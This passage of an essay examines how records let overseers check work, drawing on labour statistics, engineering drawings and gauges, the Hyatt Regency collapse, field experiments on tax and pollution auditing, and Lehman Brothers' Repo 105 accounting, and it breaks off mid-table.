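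Trump first chose E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of the bureau, as commissioner, but withdrew the nomination when some Republicans opposed it. William Wiatrowski, a longtime deputy, ran the bureau until August 2026, when the Senate voted 51 to 47 to confirm Brett Matsumoto, a bureau economist. Matsumoto promised that career staff would approve any change in methods and that the bureau would announce it in advance.

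Mutikani reports no evidence that anyone has manipulated the data since the dismissal. The bureau has continued to publish bad news, including large downward revisions on the day of Matsumoto's confirmation. In early October 2026, a month before the midterm elections, it reported that employers had added only 29,000 jobs in September. Three days after the vote, it raised that figure to 60,000 and announced 165,000 new jobs for October (Cameron, 2026, *Trump gets major jobs report boost after midterms rattle markets*). Someone trying to help the president would have released the better figures before the vote. In December, the bureau reported a loss of 6,000 jobs in November and lowered its total for the previous two months by 78,000 (PBS News, 2026, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*).

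A few honest reports cannot rule out small changes to the official figures, but large changes would be hard to hide for long. Argentina's government replaced the official in charge of the consumer price index in 2007. The economist Alberto Cavallo then collected prices from supermarket websites and found that inflation averaged about 20 per cent a year from late 2007 to early 2011, while the official figure was about 8 per cent. Americans have similar ways to check their government's figures, including private price and payroll data, but most of these cover only part of the economy.

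The rules that protect American statisticians have become weaker. *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* (Wang, 2026) revealed that the Commerce Department, which oversees the Census Bureau, had removed a ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy. In COPAFS's *Request to Reconsider Specific Revisions* (2026), a group that included the American Statistical Association asked in October for the ban to be restored and for whistleblowers to be explicitly protected. The administration is also stripping job protections from an estimated 50,000 federal employees who work on policy. Erica Groshen, a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, fears that these will come to include statisticians, who do not make policy but whose figures affect it.

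A bureau can also become less able to inform people without anyone altering its figures. More than a third of senior posts at the Bureau of Labor Statistics were vacant at the start of 2026, and Heckman (2026), in *Staffing cuts are leaving federal statistical agencies stretched thin*, reports that experts expect the lost expertise to take time to replace. The bureau had already reduced the sample of prices behind its inflation figures because it lacked resources. A 43-day government shutdown in 2025 prevented it from carrying out its October household survey, so it had no unemployment rate to publish for that month, the first such gap in its history. Employers' tax records can still show how many people had jobs that month, but not how many others were looking for one.

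## Did engineering drawings let people inspect what they had not made?

An engineering drawing describes something that nobody has made yet, whereas jobs figures and death rates describe things that have already happened. The drawing is a specification, which states in advance what the work must satisfy, like the baker's order for forty loaves of 800 grams. An overseer can use it before the work starts to decide whether to allow the work, and afterwards to check whether the makers followed the drawing.

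### Plan and elevation

A picture in perspective is a poor guide for a carpenter. Suppose an artist traces two posts on a pane of glass one metre from her eye. Both posts are two metres tall, but one stands 4 metres away from her and the other 8. On the glass, the near post is 50 centimetres tall and the far one 25, because

height on the glass = real height × distance to the glass ÷ distance to the post

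The carpenter could not work out the real heights from this picture unless he knew how far away each post stood.

An engineer instead imagines carrying each point of the object to the paper along parallel lines. The lines run straight down for a plan, which is the view from above, and straight across for an elevation, the view from the front or side. Any edge parallel to the paper then keeps its true length, or a fixed fraction of it if the drawing is to scale, however far away the edge is. At a scale of 1 to 20, both posts are 10 centimetres tall in the elevation.

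A sloping edge looks too short, but a draughtsman can work out its true length from two views. Suppose a cable runs from the top of a 12-metre mast to a peg 3 metres east and 4 metres north of the mast's foot. In the plan the cable is 5 metres long, since √(3² + 4²) = 5. It is about 12.4 metres long in an elevation drawn from the south, and 12.6 in one drawn from the east. All three lengths are too short, but the draughtsman can take the 5 metres from the plan and the 12-metre height from an elevation, draw them as the short sides of a right-angled triangle, and measure the long side to get the cable's true length of 13 metres.

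Architects and shipwrights had used plans and elevations long before the French geometer Gaspard Monge began teaching military engineers in the 1760s. Monge turned their methods into a general system for solving problems like the cable one. French engineers valued this kind of drawing because it let one person design a thing and another make it, according to a London Review of Books review of *Engineering the Revolution* (1997), Ken Alder's history of French gunmaking. In principle, the engineers could draw exactly what they wanted and leave the workers no discretion.

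British engineers mostly taught themselves to draw, but they used drawings in a similar way. *Delineating a Rational Profession* (Robertson, 2015) describes these drawings as a way to control subordinates at a distance. The drawings also had the status of contracts, so draughtsmen used uniform lines that left little room for argument.

A ruled line on such a drawing required workmen to make a straight edge or a flat surface, which was one of the hardest things to produce in metal. To make flat surfaces, they filed three plates and tested each against the other two. Two plates can match perfectly if one bulges and the other is hollow, but all three can match one another only if every plate is flat. The workmen could therefore check a plate without already having a perfect one.

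### Tolerance

No workman can make a shaft exactly 20 millimetres wide, so a useful drawing also has to state a tolerance, the amount by which a part may differ from its specified size. Suppose a drawing allows shafts from 19.95 to 20.05 millimetres wide and holes from 20.07 to 20.13. Every acceptable shaft then fits every acceptable hole, with a gap of between 0.02 millimetres (the widest shaft in the narrowest hole) and 0.18 millimetres (the narrowest shaft in the widest hole).

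This makes inspection much easier. With 100 shafts and 100 holes there are 10,000 possible pairs, but an inspector needs to check only 200 parts. He can pass a shaft without seeing any of the holes, which may be in a factory abroad. He doesn't need to measure the shaft either, because it is acceptable if it enters a ring 20.05 millimetres wide but won't enter one of 19.95.

The inspector relies on the designer to have chosen the limits well. If the drawing allowed shafts up to 20.10 millimetres, a shaft of 20.09 and a hole of 20.07 would both pass inspection but would not fit together.

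### Cannonballs and gunlocks

French inspectors had long used a ring as wide as the cannon's barrel to reject balls that were too big. Balls that were too small let gas escape around them, which weakened the shot, but inspectors judged this by eye. A group of reformers led by Jean-Baptiste Vaquette de Gribeauval, who became inspector-general of the French artillery in 1775, added a second, slightly narrower ring that an acceptable ball could not pass through.

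The reformers suspected that many inspectors had personal and financial ties to the people whose work they judged. With two rings, anyone who doubted an inspector's verdict could repeat the test. The reformers also insisted that the arsenal at Strasbourg make all the gauges, so a local inspector could not help a supplier by using an inaccurate ring. An egg-shaped ball could still pass by slipping through the wide ring end first and sticking in the narrow one, so the reformers introduced special equipment to test for roundness.

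Gribeauval also standardised the guns and their carriages. Berkowitz and Dumez (2016) point out in *The Gribeauval system, or the issue of standardization in the 18th century* that this required new techniques of production and measurement, as well as trained officers.

The lock of a musket, the mechanism that fires it, was a much harder problem than a ball. It had many parts that touched one another, so small errors could add up. If five parts in a row were each 0.05 millimetres too long, the last would be 0.25 millimetres out of place. Gunsmiths filed the parts of each lock until they worked together, so a soldier could not simply replace a broken part with one from another musket.

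In July 1785 the gunsmith Honoré Blanc sorted the pieces of 50 locks into bins and assembled several working locks from them in front of Thomas Jefferson, then the American ambassador. According to Works in Progress, workmen had shaped each part by hand to match an ideal model, using jigs to guide their tools and gauges and calipers to check the result.

The demonstration took place in the dungeon of the Château de Vincennes, where Blanc had his workshop partly for his own protection. The army bought its muskets from merchants, who gave the work to artisans. Both groups made their living by bargaining locally over what was good enough, and uniform parts would have left them much less to bargain over. Military engineers could have disobedient workers imprisoned, but the artisans could riot, and the merchants could complain to the royal court or sell their guns elsewhere. AllAboutLean's *230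 Years of Interchangeable Parts* describes how gunsmiths supplied the American revolutionaries at a higher profit, while the French army tried and failed to force them to sell to it.

Writers disagree about whether the craftsmen or the soldiers deserve sympathy. According to AllAboutLean, the army's real aim was to replace headstrong craftsmen with docile, unskilled workers. Works in Progress argues that the gunsmiths' guild protected its members but left soldiers with shoddy, expensive muskets. These views are compatible, since gauges could protect soldiers from bad muskets and still take away craftsmen's independence.

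### The 3 per cent test

Blanc later moved to Roanne, in central France, where by the early nineteenth century his factory was producing 10,000 locks a year. Its costs were high, and workers still had to finish many parts with a file. Jean-Jacques-Basilien Gassendi, whom Napoleon put in charge of the artillery, thought small imperfections didn't matter if the weapon worked as a whole, and that inspectors should respect the artisans' knowledge. According to the London Review of Books, tests he arranged himself suggested that perhaps only 3 per cent of the locks were interchangeable.

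Most of the individual parts could have been interchangeable despite this figure. The locks in Jefferson's demonstration had at least nine kinds of part. Suppose Gassendi counted a lock as interchangeable only if all nine fitted without filing, and that each part had the same, independent chance of fitting. If that chance was 90 per cent, only 39 per cent of the locks would pass (0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39). If it was 68 per cent, about 3 per cent would.

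Blanc's demonstration is not conclusive either, because he supplied the parts and needed only a few locks to work. The American gunmaker Eli Whitney gave officials a similar demonstration in 1801, but parts of his surviving muskets are not interchangeable, and Lienhard calls his work a scam. Battlefield repairs would have been a better test of Blanc's locks, but the authorities did not let him engrave the factory's name on them, so nobody could easily tell them from ordinary ones. The Roanne factory closed in 1807, and Lienhard says that by about 1850 the French military had never heard of interchangeable parts.

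### Drawing, gauge or state power?

In the French case, inspectors seem to have relied more on gauges than on drawings. Two rings were enough to check a cannonball, and Blanc's workmen were copying a model. Drawings matter more when an engineer wants something new, because there is no model to copy. Manufacturers later used drawings and gauges together. The manual *Principles of Interchangeable Manufacturing* covers both how to mark dimensions on drawings and how to equip a factory with gauges.

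The checks depended on state power to have any effect. The army could reject a bad musket, but it couldn't force a merchant to supply a good one. Blanc's project also depended on patrons in the artillery, and it ended when someone with influence over Napoleon opposed it.

Cost was at least as important, because a gauge can identify a bad part but cannot make good ones cheaper. BBC's *How interchangeable parts revolutionised the way things are made* argues that machine tools were the key, such as the water-powered drill that John Wilkinson used to bore cannon. The American army wanted uniform guns, and manufacturers increasingly had machines that could make them at a profit. At the Great Exhibition of 1851 in London, American manufacturers impressed the British public with rifles made from interchangeable parts.

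Gauges did not always let just anyone inspect parts. The American Precision Museum's *Tool of the Month* describes a set from the gunmakers Robbins & Lawrence with 83 holes and 89 slots, none labelled. The writer wonders whether this was meant to keep the gauges in the hands of trained inspectors, and whether some slots were spares for others that had worn too wide. A worn slot would have let through parts that were too big, so the gauges had to be inspected too.

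### Approving ships on paper

English officials had been using drawings to oversee shipbuilding for two centuries by the time Blanc met Jefferson. Sixteenth-century shipwrights could build a large ship without drawing it. They remembered rules of proportion and worked out the hull's curves in the yard with full-size wooden templates. A royal official who wanted to judge a design had little to look at until the frames went up.

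Mathew Baker, one of Elizabeth I's master shipwrights, drew ships to scale on paper. *Mathew Baker and the Art of the Shipwright* (Johnston, 1994) quotes a 1588 letter in which the navy's principal officers told Baker and two colleagues to draw up fair plans of some proposed ships for the Lord Admiral, so "that her Majesty may see them". Baker also recalled meetings at the house of Lord Burghley, the queen's treasurer, where members of the Privy Council looked at plans with the shipwrights and decided what to build. Like Latour's immutable mobiles, a drawing could travel to Westminster, and the councillors could use it to bargain over a ship before paying for any timber.

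Johnston argues that the plans made questions of performance and price visible to people who knew little about dockyards. The claim about price is easier to accept. McGee says in *The Amsler Integrator and the Burden of Calculation* (1998) that the plans were attractive mainly because they saved money. Dockyard workers drew parts of the plan at full size on the floor of a large room called a mould loft and used the drawing to work out the dimensions of thousands of timbers. Different people could then cut the timbers at the same time, with less waste than if they had trimmed each piece until it fitted. After 1600, English warships had measured plans, but wooden merchant ships almost never did. McGee attributes this to merchant shipbuilders already having profitable methods and no reason to pay for a drawing office.

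Even shipwrights could not predict from a drawing how well a ship would perform. They knew that a wider ship was steadier but slower, but not how much speed they would lose by adding a foot to the width. They often told stories of two ships built to the same plan, one of which sailed well and the other badly. Lord Burghley could have learned a ship's length from a plan, but not whether it would sail well or whether its timber was sound.

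In principle, a plan contained some of the information needed to predict whether a ship would capsize. When a ship leans over, its weight pulls down through its centre of gravity, while the water pushes up through the centre of the submerged part of the hull. The tendency to turn upright again is

righting force = weight of the ship × horizontal distance between the downward pull and the upward push

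A designer could use a plan to calculate the shape of a ship's submerged part at each angle, and so where the water would push. Mathematicians had worked out how to do this by 1800, but the calculations were so long, and so little help in improving a ship, that hardly anyone did them before 1860. According to *Ships and Science* (McGee, 2006), a review of the book of that name, theory played no meaningful part in ship design until 1870. In the 1880s, designers began to use the Amsler integrator, a mechanical device that measured the cross-sections on a plan and made the work simple enough for apprentices.

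The centre of gravity was harder to find, because it depended on the weight and position of everything on board. In September 1870 the British warship *Captain* capsized in a gale, killing about 480 men. The ship was heavier than designed and floated more than a foot too low, which made it less able to recover from a steep lean. Even an accurate calculation from the original drawings would have overstated the finished ship's stability.

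The navy also kept in close touch with its shipbuilders. Private yards built most of its smaller warships. Fugetsu (2025), in *Britain as a Contractor State*, found that between 1688 and 1714 the officials responsible for shipbuilding often helped these contractors more than their agreements required.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways

Many cities now require builders to get their plans approved before construction, much as Elizabeth's councillors did with ships. In 1978 Kansas City, Missouri, approved plans for a Hyatt Regency hotel with three walkways hanging across its lobby. The fourth-floor walkway was directly above the second-floor one. These two walkways fell into the crowded lobby on the evening of 17 July 1981, about a year after the hotel opened, and killed 114 people.

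The National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982) traced the disaster to the connections between the walkways and the steel rods they hung from. In the original plans, each rod ran from the roof through a beam of the fourth-floor walkway and then through a beam of the second-floor one. The nut under each beam supported only that walkway. The steel fabricator, Havens Steel, proposed replacing each rod with two shorter ones, one running from the roof to the fourth-floor beam and the other from that beam to the second-floor walkway.

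Suppose each walkway puts a load of one tonne on each of its connections.

| | One long rod | Two shorter rods |
|---|---|---|
| Load on the rod at the roof | 2 tonnes | 2 tonnes |
| Load on the fourth-floor connection | 1 tonne | 2 tonnes |
| Load on the second-floor connection | 1 tonne | 1 tonne |

The change doubled the load on the fourth-floor connection, because the lower walkway now hung from the upper one. The load on the rod at the roof stayed the same, since it held up both walkways in either design.

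The investigators estimated that even in the original design, with the long rods, the connections would have had only about 60 per cent of the strength that the city's building code required. That would have been enough to hold the roughly 63 people on the two walkways that evening. With the shorter rods, the walkways could barely support their own weight. When they fell, the load on a fourth-floor connection was at most 31 per cent of what one built to the code should have been able to bear.

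Poor workmanship played no significant part, and the walkways generally matched the fabricator's detailed shop drawings. An inspector who compared the two would have found little wrong. To find the fault, someone had to work out whether the connection shown in the drawings was strong enough.

### Who checked the drawings

The shop drawings carried the stamps of the contractor, the architect and the structural engineer. Like the seals at Umma, these stamps proved that people had accepted a record, but not that they had checked it. According to Judge Smith's opinion for the Missouri Court of Appeals in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988), a technician at the engineering firm, G.C.E., compared the sizes and materials with the design drawings. The technician also asked Daniel Duncan, the engineer in charge of the project, about the change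 from one rod to two. Duncan replied that it was "basically the same as the one rod concept". He and the firm's president, Jack Gillum, approved the drawings without reviewing the connection.

Structure magazine's *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited* notes that G.C.E.'s own policy called for a fuller check of any connection whose failure could bring down the structure. Duncan said he had expected Havens to design the connections. But his drawings gave Havens the impression that Duncan had already designed them, and left out load information that his earlier sketches had included. Each firm could therefore believe that the other had done the calculation. According to *Hyatt Regency Walkway Collapse*, the firms also discussed the rods by telephone and later disagreed about what they had said.

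The city also reviewed the walkway design, but the notes investigators obtained from that review were about how long the steel would withstand a fire. A testing agency inspected bolted connections in August 1979 but reported that it could not reach the walkways.

The engineers had another chance to find the fault when part of the lobby roof collapsed during construction. The owner paid G.C.E. an extra fee to check the design of the whole lobby, and Gillum promised to look personally at every connection in the hotel. The firm then reported that it had checked the walkways and found them satisfactory, but it had checked only the steel in the roof.

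The stamps and seals did make it easier to hold someone responsible afterwards. Under Missouri law, Gillum's seal on the design drawings made him responsible for the whole engineering project, because he had not disclaimed any part of it. The engineers argued that their profession customarily left such connections to fabricators, but the court held that custom could not override the law. It upheld the state board's decision to revoke both men's licences and the firm's certificate, and ruled that they could have been disciplined even if the walkways had never fallen.

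## What do experiments show when a new record is introduced?

Historians can rarely tell what a new record achieved by itself, because institutions tend to change several things at once. If American railways became more honest after the Hepburn Act, the inspections or the threat of prison could explain it as easily as the uniform accounts. People who adopt a record also differ from those who don't. A merchant who took up double entry may already have been more careful than his neighbours.

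Economists have avoided both problems by working with governments that introduce a record in some places but not others. If a lottery decides which factories get a new kind of inspection, the two groups of factories should be alike on average in every other way, provided there are enough of them. If they later differ by more than chance can explain, the inspections are the likely cause. Where a lottery is impossible, researchers can study a reform that starts on different dates in different cities, and check whether each city's figures change when it starts there. This is weaker evidence, since something else may have changed at the same time.

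Researchers also need a second source of information. If a factory reports more pollution after a reform, it may be polluting more or it may have started telling the truth, and researchers can't tell which from its reports alone.

### One sale in two sets of books

Value-added tax (VAT) gives buyers a reason to record purchases that sellers might prefer to hide. Suppose a sawmill in Chile sells wood to a carpenter for 1,000 pesos, and he makes a table and sells it to a family for 1,600. Each firm pays 19 per cent of the difference between its sales and its purchases. If we ignore the sawmill's own purchases, it owes 190 pesos, and the carpenter owes 19 per cent of 600, or 114.

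The sawmill could save 190 pesos in tax by leaving the sale out of its books. But the carpenter needs a receipt to deduct the cost of the wood, and without one he would owe 304 pesos instead of 114. He therefore keeps evidence of the sale that an auditor can find. Hiding only this sale would gain the two firms nothing overall, since the carpenter would lose the 190 pesos the sawmill saved. Matching records are stronger evidence here than in Venice, where both figures might come from the agent, because the buyer benefits from a higher figure and the seller from a lower one.

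The family has no tax to deduct, so it has no reason to ask for a receipt. If the carpenter hides the sale of the table, it won't appear in anyone else's books. Some countries have tried to give shoppers a reason to ask by entering receipts in a lottery, letting people deduct part of the VAT from their income tax, or fining those who don't ask.

In *No Taxation without Information*, Pomeranz (2015) tested whether this paper trail discourages cheating. She varied firms' fear of an audit, since she could not abolish VAT for half of Chile's firms. The tax authority sent letters to about 102,000 randomly chosen firms, warning that it had selected them for analysis and might audit them if it found irregularities. Another 306,605 firms got no letter. Over the next four months, the letter raised the median monthly VAT payment by 7.6 per cent. A letter praising Chileans for paying their taxes and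 another about the authority's website had no comparable effect, so the firms were probably responding to the threat of an audit.

Pomeranz then looked at which figures the firms had changed, reasoning that a firm already honest about some of its sales would have little to correct in those figures. Among 133,156 firms that sold to both consumers and other firms, the letter raised by 1.33 percentage points the chance that a firm would declare more sales to consumers than in the same month a year earlier. For sales to other firms, the rise was 0.12 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

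This is good evidence that firms had cheated less where a paper trail existed, but it is indirect. The experiment randomized which firms got a letter, not which sales had a paper trail, and sales to consumers differ from other sales in more than receipts. Firms might also have thought the letter was aimed at shops, although Pomeranz found no sign of this when she tested the wording on nearly 100 firm representatives. We also can't tell from the results how much extra tax the paper trail brings in.

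Small firms responded more strongly to the letter than larger ones. Pomeranz's estimates suggest that much of the difference arises because small firms sell more to consumers. A review of tax research on the website VoxDev gives another reason large firms may cheat less. A firm can try to persuade its staff and trading partners to keep quiet about hidden sales, but this becomes harder as more people know about them.

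### Who pays the recorder

A buyer's receipt is useful because the buyer does not share the seller's interest in hiding the sale, but an auditor whose income depends on a company may be much more willing to hide what the company wants hidden. In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat introduced yearly environmental audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollutants in its smoke and waste water, and sent a report to the state regulator.

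Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, when a proper one at a textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000. The rules looked strict, though. An audit firm could not keep the same client for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could take away its certificate for a false report.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tried a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They randomly chose about half of the 473 factories that qualified for audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, they assigned auditors to these factories at random and paid the auditors from a common fund, with a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees in the first year.

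The researchers also arranged backchecks, in which a second team repeats a sample of measurements to test whether a record is accurate. Staff from engineering colleges arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit, and repeated a fifth of the readings. In the second year, auditors whose readings more closely matched the backchecks earned more, from 35,000 rupees an audit for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

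The other factories went on hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the experiment, the researchers backchecked a sample of these factories too, without warning the auditors. The table below shows the share of readings for suspended particles, a common air pollutant, that fell just inside the legal limit (75 to 100 per cent of it).

| Who chose and paid the auditor | Auditors' readings just inside the limit | Backcheck readings just inside the limit |
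|---|---|---|
| The factory | 73% | 19% |
| The researchers | 39% | 14% |

Where factories hired their own auditors, 59 per cent of the backcheck readings were over the limit, compared with only 7 per cent of the auditors' readings. The auditors also reported fewer very low readings than the backcheckers did. This makes sense if the auditors were inventing figures to avoid the cost of measuring, because a figure just inside the limit was good enough.

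Across all the pollutants, auditors working for the factories falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as legal. The new arrangement cut this false reporting by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements at once reported more pollution at the factories that had not hired them, so the improvement did not come simply from using more honest firms.

Duflo and colleagues changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so they could not measure how much each change contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests the bonuses helped, but they were not randomly assigned. The changes may also depend on one another. If the researchers had only raised the fee, auditors could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing figures. If they had only added backchecks, factories could still have shopped around for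 a lenient auditor. The backcheckers might have begun to collude with auditors if the arrangement had lasted longer than two years.

### Replacing the recorder with a machine

City officials in China had a stake in the air pollution readings they reported, because the central government could use those readings to judge them. In 2012 the government announced a network of automatic monitors that would send their readings directly to Beijing and the public. *E vs G Environmental Policy and Earnings Manipulation in China*, a 2025 conference paper, explains that continuous monitoring stopped local authorities from reporting only the cleaner days or hours.

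*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compares the pollution each monitoring station reported just before and just after its city switched to the new system. The American Economic Association's summary of the research gives the sample as 654 stations in 123 cities. The method, called a regression discontinuity, relies on the air itself not changing abruptly on the day of the switch. An unusually smoky week could distort the result for one city, but because cities switched on different days, it is unlikely to coincide with the switch in all of them.

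Reported levels of PM10, particles less than ten micrometres across, immediately rose by 35 per cent and stayed higher.

A jump like this can reflect honest errors in the old measurements as well as deliberate under-reporting, and its size does not distinguish between them. Either way, the old figures had misled residents. After the switch, people searched online more often for face masks and air filters, and Greenstone and colleagues found that such searches strongly predict purchases. The new record was therefore useful to residents as well as to officials in Beijing.

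Local officials could still tamper with automatic monitors. In 2016, environmental officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton into the monitors' intakes to lower the readings, and a court later jailed them. One way to check a government's monitors is to compare them with someone else's. In *Air pollution data in five Chinese cities differs for local VS US* (2021), Jesse Turiel and Robert Kaufmann found statistically significant differences between the readings of local governments' stations and those of monitors at American embassies and consulates.

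### Days nobody measured

An accurate instrument can still produce a misleading record if it runs only part of the time and people know when. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on particles in the air and uses monitors to judge whether each county complies. Many monitors collect particles on a filter that someone has to take to a laboratory. By the EPA's figures, running such a site costs about $41,000 a year for daily sampling and $21,000 for sampling every sixth day. Between 2001 and 2013, 42 per cent of the monitors ran every sixth day, on dates the EPA published in advance.

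Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite images to study the air around pollution monitors that ran only one day in six. The satellite passed over whether or not the monitor was running, and measured how much sunlight the particles in the air blocked. The air held 1.6 per cent fewer particles on monitored days than on unmonitored ones.

The schedule works almost as well as a lottery for this purpose. Traffic and factory work follow a seven-day week, but a six-day cycle falls on every day of the week equally often, so weekends cannot explain the gap. Zou also looked for a gap where nobody had a reason to create one. He found none around monitors that ran every day, and the gap disappeared when a six-day monitor was retired.

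A gap of 1.6 per cent is small, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. But it was more than 7 per cent when a county's recent pollution had been close to the legal limit, and almost zero when the same county's air had recently been good. The record was therefore least reliable when a county was at risk of breaking the limit, which can make it lose highway money and bring stricter rules for its factories.

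When local governments expect bad air, they issue warnings asking people to pollute less. Zou found that these warnings were 10 per cent more likely on monitored days in 346 cities and metropolitan areas. This suggests that local governments helped to produce the gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days, but the satellite data cannot show which factories cut back, because each measurement covers a square ten kilometres across.

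A local government can also keep a day of bad air off the record by switching off the monitor. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, checked whether monitors were more likely to miss a reading when the local government had issued a pollution warning. These warnings are based on the government's own forecasts, so they show when it expected bad air. At one monitor in Jersey City, the sampling rate fell by a third on days with a warning. The researchers found clusters of monitors with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas nationwide.

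The backcheckers in Gujarat also repeated only a fraction of the readings, but auditors could not tell in advance which ones. The EPA's calendar let people plan around the monitors. The agency chose a regular cycle because random days would have been harder to administer.

Continuous monitors would close the gap, but Zou calculated that, if the trend at the time continued, the fine-particle network would not be fully continuous until 2035. In September 2025 the EPA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (2025), published an evaluation of whether the agency's oversight and use of air monitoring had led to under-reported pollution. Some sites still operated only once every three, six or twelve days, on a predictable schedule.

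### Paying only for work on record

India's rural employment programme offers villagers paid work on public projects such as roads and ponds. Local officials used to receive money in advance, based on forecasts of what they would need. This made it fairly easy to claim for work that nobody had done.

Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2020), in *E-governance, Accountability, and Leakage in Public Programs*, studied a reform in the state of Bihar that released money only after officials had entered their actual expenses in an electronic system. The reform also removed some of the administrative levels that requests for money had passed through. A lottery chose 69 of 195 blocks (the administrative areas below a district) to use the new system.

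Spending on the programme fell by 24 per cent, but villagers got at least as much work. In a 2016 version of the research, Banerjee and colleagues reported that an independent household survey had found no effect on the work people did or the wages they received. The later version reports a slight increase in employment. Most of the missing claims had therefore probably been false.

Two other measures were consistent with this result. The official database listed fewer nonexistent households, and the programme officials' wealth fell by 10 per cent. The officials still wrote the record, but they now had to document their spending before receiving the money, which made false claims easier to detect.

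The villagers gained much less than the treasury. The reform was meant to stop theft, but it did not clearly raise their wages, and they waited longer to be paid. When the Indian government extended the reform to the rest of the country, spending fell by 19 per cent and stayed lower. We could not tell from the spending figure alone whether officials were stealing less or villagers were working less.

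### Does anyone act on the record?

Chile had a paper trail long before Pomeranz's letters, but some firms had little reason to fear it. Most of these firms kept handwritten books that the tax authority could see only during an audit. In another experiment, Pomeranz studied 5,600 very small, mostly rural firms that the authority suspected of cheating. Many reported buying more than they sold, month after month, without going out of business.

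This is what the carpenter's books would look like if he hid the sale of the table but still deducted the cost of the wood. To look less suspicious, he could agree with the sawmill to hide the sale of the wood too. He would lose a deduction of 190 pesos, but the sawmill would save the same amount, and together they would avoid all 304 pesos of tax on the table. If he then expected an audit, he might insist on a proper receipt for the wood, and the sawmill would have to declare the sale.

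The tax authority told half of the 5,600 firms, chosen at random, that it would audit them in a few months. During the audits, officials copied the names of suppliers and customers the firms had traded with before the announcement. The announcement made suppliers about 4 percentage points more likely to declare more VAT than a year earlier. It had no detectable effect on customers. Pomeranz had predicted this because a customer with a new receipt can deduct more and so owes less.

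The authority audited only about 27 per cent of the firms because of administrative delays and a large earthquake, so this result is less certain than the one from the letters. But it fits the idea that the paper trail worked only once firms expected somebody to read it. Chile's tax authority also has a reputation for being effective and honest, and the same receipts might have much less effect in a country where firms can bribe the auditor.

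In Gujarat, the accuracy of the audits affected how much factories polluted. About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution independently and found it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories with assigned auditors. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Most of the reduction was in pollutants in waste water. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty factories without assigned auditors, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the highest readings are capped.

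Average pollution fell, but the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, probably because factories just over the limit had little reason to clean up. According to the regulator's files, when its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the factory or ordered its power cut off in over 70 per cent of cases. It did so in under 10 per cent of cases when readings were less than one and a half times the limit. The dirtiest factories had the most to fear from an accurate report, and they made nearly all the cuts in pollution.

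## How can a record that looks correct hide a problem?

A second measurement was enough to expose the auditors in Gujarat who had invented their readings. Overseers have more trouble when every entry is true, or at least defensible. People can leave something out, as the Hyatt Regency's engineer left load information off his drawings. They can move an item into a category that worries nobody, change how they measure it, or shorten an account until it omits the doubts. Official inquiries have reconstructed in detail how Lehman Brothers, JPMorgan Chase and NASA misled their overseers, or their own managers, in these ways.

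### Lehman's loans

Lehman Brothers was a New York investment bank that, like its rivals, bought most of its assets with borrowed money. A bank's leverage is the ratio of its assets to its shareholders' stake. At a leverage of 20, a 5 per cent fall in the assets' value wipes out that stake. From mid-2007, investors and rating agencies pressed investment banks to reduce their leverage. Lehman could have done so by selling assets, but many of its property loans would have sold only at a large loss, and the low prices would have raised doubts about the loans it kept.

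*Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas, 2010) explains what Lehman did instead. Valukas was the lawyer appointed by the court to investigate the bank's bankruptcy of September 2008. Banks often borrow for a few days through a repurchase agreement, or repo, in which they hand over securities for cash and promise to buy them back. This is a loan in the form of a sale, and banks normally record it as a loan. Lehman used a version it called Repo 105, in which it handed over at least $105 of securities for every $100 of cash, rather than the usual $102 or so. It used the same documents as for an ordinary repo and largely the same lenders.

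The extra securities allowed Lehman to record the loan as a sale. Under American accounting rules, a bank could do this only if it had given up control of the securities. Lehman argued that it had, because $100 in cash would not buy replacements for $105 of securities if the lender failed to return them.

Suppose a bank has securities worth $2,000 million, debts of $1,900 million and a shareholders' stake of $100 million. It borrows $200 million through Repo 105 just before the end of a quarter. Ignoring interest, its bookkeeper makes these entries, in millions of dollars:

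| Event | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Bank hands over securities for cash | Cash 200, right to buy back 10 | Securities 210 |
| Bank uses the cash to pay other debts | Other debts 200 | Cash 200 |
| *Quarter ends* | | |
| Bank borrows 200 elsewhere | Cash 200 | Other debts 200 |
| Bank buys the securities back | Securities 210 | Cash 200, right to buy back 10 |

For an ordinary repo, the bookkeeper would have debited cash, credited a loan, and left the securities on the books. The next table compares the bank's position at the end of the quarter, after it has used the cash to pay other debts.

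| | No borrowing | Ordinary repo | Repo 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,790 |
| Right to buy back | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| **Total assets** | **2,000** | **2,000** | **1,800** |
| Recorded debts | 1,900 | 1,900 | 1,700 |
| Shareholders' stake | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| **Leverage** | **20** | **20** | **18** |

The bank that used Repo 105 still needs $1,900 million, because it must pay $200 million to get its securities back. Debits equal credits at every step, so a trial balance would show no error.

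Lehman used the method at the end of each quarter on a much larger scale. The leverage figures below are for net leverage, Lehman's published version of the ratio, which leaves out some assets.

| Quarter ending | Securities moved off the balance sheet | Reported leverage | Leverage without Repo 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
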